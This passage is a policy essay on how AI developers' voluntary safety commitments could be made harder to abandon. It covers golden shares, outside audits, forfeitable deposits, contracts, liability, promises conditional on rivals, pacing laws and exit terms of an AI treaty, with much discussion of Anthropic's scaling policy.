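A veto is stronger than a notice requirement if its holder doesn't answer to the chief executive. Under Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic needs its board's approval to change the rules but only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can veto narrower decisions, such as who reviews the company's Risk Reports. Extending that veto to any loosening of the policy would take one sentence.

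However, the veto might not hold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the founders hold a special share and can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. OpenAI's directors took Altman back in 2023 after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A trustee who blocked a profitable model could face the same pressure from staff.

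Company law can make a commitment harder to withdraw from. The British government owns a special share in Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. The company cannot change certain rules in its constitution, including limits on foreign ownership, without the government's written consent. A change made without that consent has no legal effect, so the government doesn't have to punish it.

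An AI developer could write a pause rule into its constitution and give such a share to a government or an independent foundation. The rule would have to be short and stable, whereas Anthropic's policy is about 20 pages long and has changed five times this year. A government might also fail to enforce the rule if it wants its country's companies to win a race.

### Outside audit

Auditors do little to discourage open withdrawal. They matter because every other term that discourages it gives a developer a stronger reason to cheat in secret instead.

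Anthropic has promised to hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. It must also arrange an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review can stay private. Without such a request, it has promised a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and in a public review they may publish their disagreements. Williams and Freund think the company could do more to create the auditors it says don't yet exist, because a firm promise to work with them would show demand.

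A developer could still dismiss an auditor who became inconvenient. Under American securities rules, a listed company can change its financial auditor but must report the change within four business days, and the departing auditor must say in writing whether it agrees with the company's account of what happened. A similar rule for safety evaluators would give the public a warning when it had most reason to worry.

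### Money and contracts

A developer could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it if it withdrew from its safety commitment. Some companies already borrow on similar terms by issuing sustainability-linked bonds, which pay a higher interest rate if the company misses a stated environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel missed its emissions target for 2023, and the rate on the bonds tied to that target rose by a quarter of a percentage point. The contract had already set the penalty, so lenders didn't have to decide whether to retaliate.

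For a frontier developer, the penalty would have to be much larger. A quarter of a point on $10 billion is $25 million a year, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. The penalty needed also depends on whether rivals hold back too. In the repeated game, a forfeit of 2 keeps any party in a mutual bargain, but a party with a discount factor of 0.9 would hold back alone only if it risked losing 10. A developer is therefore far more likely to accept a deposit that it gets back if its rivals start racing.

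Contracts let particular people enforce a promise. In 2001 the developers of an entertainment district in Los Angeles signed an agreement with a coalition of community groups, promising local jobs and affordable housing in exchange for the groups' support. AI developers could make similar agreements with customers, investors or their own researchers. If OpenAI had promised its superalignment team computing power in a contract with delivery dates, the team's leaders could have demanded delivery instead of resigning.

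Courts usually award only what the claimant lost from a breach of contract, and a customer loses almost nothing when a developer trains a dangerous model too early. The parties can fix a sum in advance, but a court may refuse to enforce it if it looks like a punishment. A right to cancel a large order would avoid this problem, but customers can waive that right, and many would do so to get the better model. Rivals would have more reason to hold a developer to its promise, though agreements between them could breach competition law.

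### Statute and liability

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its safety framework but doesn't stop it from changing the framework. A legislature could require a regulator to approve any loosening, or set the safeguards itself. Developers would then have to persuade legislators to change the law. They sometimes succeed, as when New York removed the strongest duty from its law before it took effect, but a repeal takes time and happens in public.

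David Sacks, Trump's adviser, argued in September that product liability, enforced through the courts, should discipline AI companies instead of a system of official approvals, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The European Union's strict product liability rules begin to apply on 9 December.

Liability might discourage some withdrawals, because a victim's lawyer could use the abandoned policy to show that the company had known about the danger. But a developer that drops a safeguard pays no damages until someone is hurt, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that a company shouldn't escape liability merely because it complied with a safety law.

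### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional commitments answer Anthropic's objection to holding back alone. The appendix on competitors in Anthropic's Version 3.4 contains three.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
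| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence of this, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automated research and seems likely to accelerate progress further. If the effective scale of models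 normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

That threshold is no longer remote. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a company document dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met it. Both statements can be true, since they concern different models. But the first promise also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company's expectations could be enough to make that promise apply.

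Even so, Anthropic probably doesn't have to delay anything. OpenAI and Google are so close that it can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It also can't have strong evidence that every competitor is careful if one of them is careless or keeps its safeguards secret. If four rivals are about to build highly capable models, and three have excellent safeguards while the fourth has poor ones, the second promise doesn't require Anthropic to match the three careful ones. Anthropic therefore has to delay if it is far ahead or if every competitor is careful, but not in a close race with one reckless competitor, where restraint is hardest and may matter most.

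Anthropic also judges for itself whether its conditions are met. Its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to decide and will have to use its best judgement. It is bound only if the evidence is "clear" or "strong", so it is released if there is any doubt. An embedded evaluator could make the decision instead and publish the reasons. Anthropic could also promise to match whichever rivals are careful, even if others are not.

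Identical conditional promises can end in deadlock. If OpenAI and Google copied Anthropic's second promise word for word, all three would be bound once all were careful, but while all were careless, each could truthfully say that its condition had not been met. Treaties often solve this by setting a rule for when they take effect. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. If competition law allowed it, developers could leave signed promises with a regulator, to take effect together once every named company had signed.

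### Moving the promise into law

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A month earlier, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The mechanism would need participation from the leading developers and a credible way to show that they had taken part, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

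Anthropic took arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under the 1987 treaty on these missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them and inspected each other's sites, which is an encouraging example of verification. The treaty's exit terms are less encouraging. In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty and gave six months' notice, and it left in August.

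Amodei had already called for mandatory testing of the most dangerous capabilities in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November plan goes further. According to Parekh's summary in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, and each company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The law would also set capability thresholds that a developer could not pass until its safety and security had caught up. This last requirement resembles Anthropic's old pause commitment, but Anthropic's board could not remove it from a statute.

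In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier before it uses that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone. He said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short delay prevents developers from immediately using a new model to work on its successor.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add 84 days in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540.

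Amodei adopted the short wait "as an experiment", and Parekh reports that he describes all of Anthropic's recent voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. After the quarrel over the pause commitment, this is at least honest. But Anthropic could end the wait at any time without breaking its word, so a rival deciding whether to hold back would be unwise to rely on it.

Anthropic's prospectus helps explain its caution. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not automate AI research, and that, apart from embedding evaluators, it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

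### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). He was accusing the companies of using regulation to protect themselves from competition. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion. This suspicion is fair for any industry that asks to be regulated, and Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of this before.

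The plan's licensing system fits the accusation better than its waiting period does. Complying with the licensing rules would be expensive, and a newcomer approaching the frontier would have less money for it than Anthropic or Google, though companies still far behind would be exempt. The waiting period would hurt the leader most, because it would have to wait after each new record while its rivals caught up.

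The strongest evidence for capture came from an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

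Legislators can adopt the duties Amodei proposes and refuse any exemption from state law without first judging his motives. Anthropic has promised a fuller policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework's terms on state law will be a good test of the accusation about his motives.

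### How a state would leave an AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 with unusually demanding exit terms. The treaty would have no end date. A state could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same grounds on which the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But the state would have to give twelve months' notice.

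During that year, the departing state would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable, under international supervision. After it left, other states could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

These terms address Helfer's concern that a state could collect the benefits of membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then leave to build weapons. In the repeated game, they push the gain from leaving towards zero, because a state that had followed the rules would leave without the means to race.

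A state that wanted to race would presumably refuse to hand over its chips. Its refusal would give the others up to a year's warning, but they would then have to stop it themselves, possibly by force. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and by joining it would give other countries a say over how it used that power even after it left. Stricter exit terms in the draft will therefore make it harder to persuade the United States, the most important state, to join.

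### Will developers promise less?

The same objection applies to companies. If a developer would forfeit a billion dollars by withdrawing, its lawyers would advise it to promise only what it already planned to do. The honesty that Williams and Freund prefer may in practice lead to commitments like Anthropic's 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends.

A promise to wait longer could produce more waiting even if it were easier to abandon. If Anthropic promised 60 days and kept the promise for more than about 23% of its frontier models, it would wait longer on average than under a 14-day rule that it always followed (14 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.23). But anyone who planned on 60 days might be wrong most of the time. The longer average would also do little good if the company skipped the wait for its most powerful models, as it would be most tempted to do.

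Making a commitment easy to leave doesn't guarantee that companies will promise anything bold, either. The companies that signed the White House Accord can leave it freely, yet they accepted no limit on what they may train. The 2023 pause commitment was bold and easy to leave, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

The penalty for withdrawal should probably depend on the promise. A developer can admit evaluators, give notice of changes and publish its test results even if all its rivals are racing, so it can reasonably accept a heavy penalty for abandoning these duties. Stopping training could ruin a company whose rivals carried on. No sensible board would accept a large unconditional penalty for breaking that promise, but it might accept one that lapsed if an independent body certified that a rival had started racing. A fixed term would also make the risk easier to accept. A company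 unwilling to promise a 60-day wait forever might bind itself for its next two models and then decide whether to renew.
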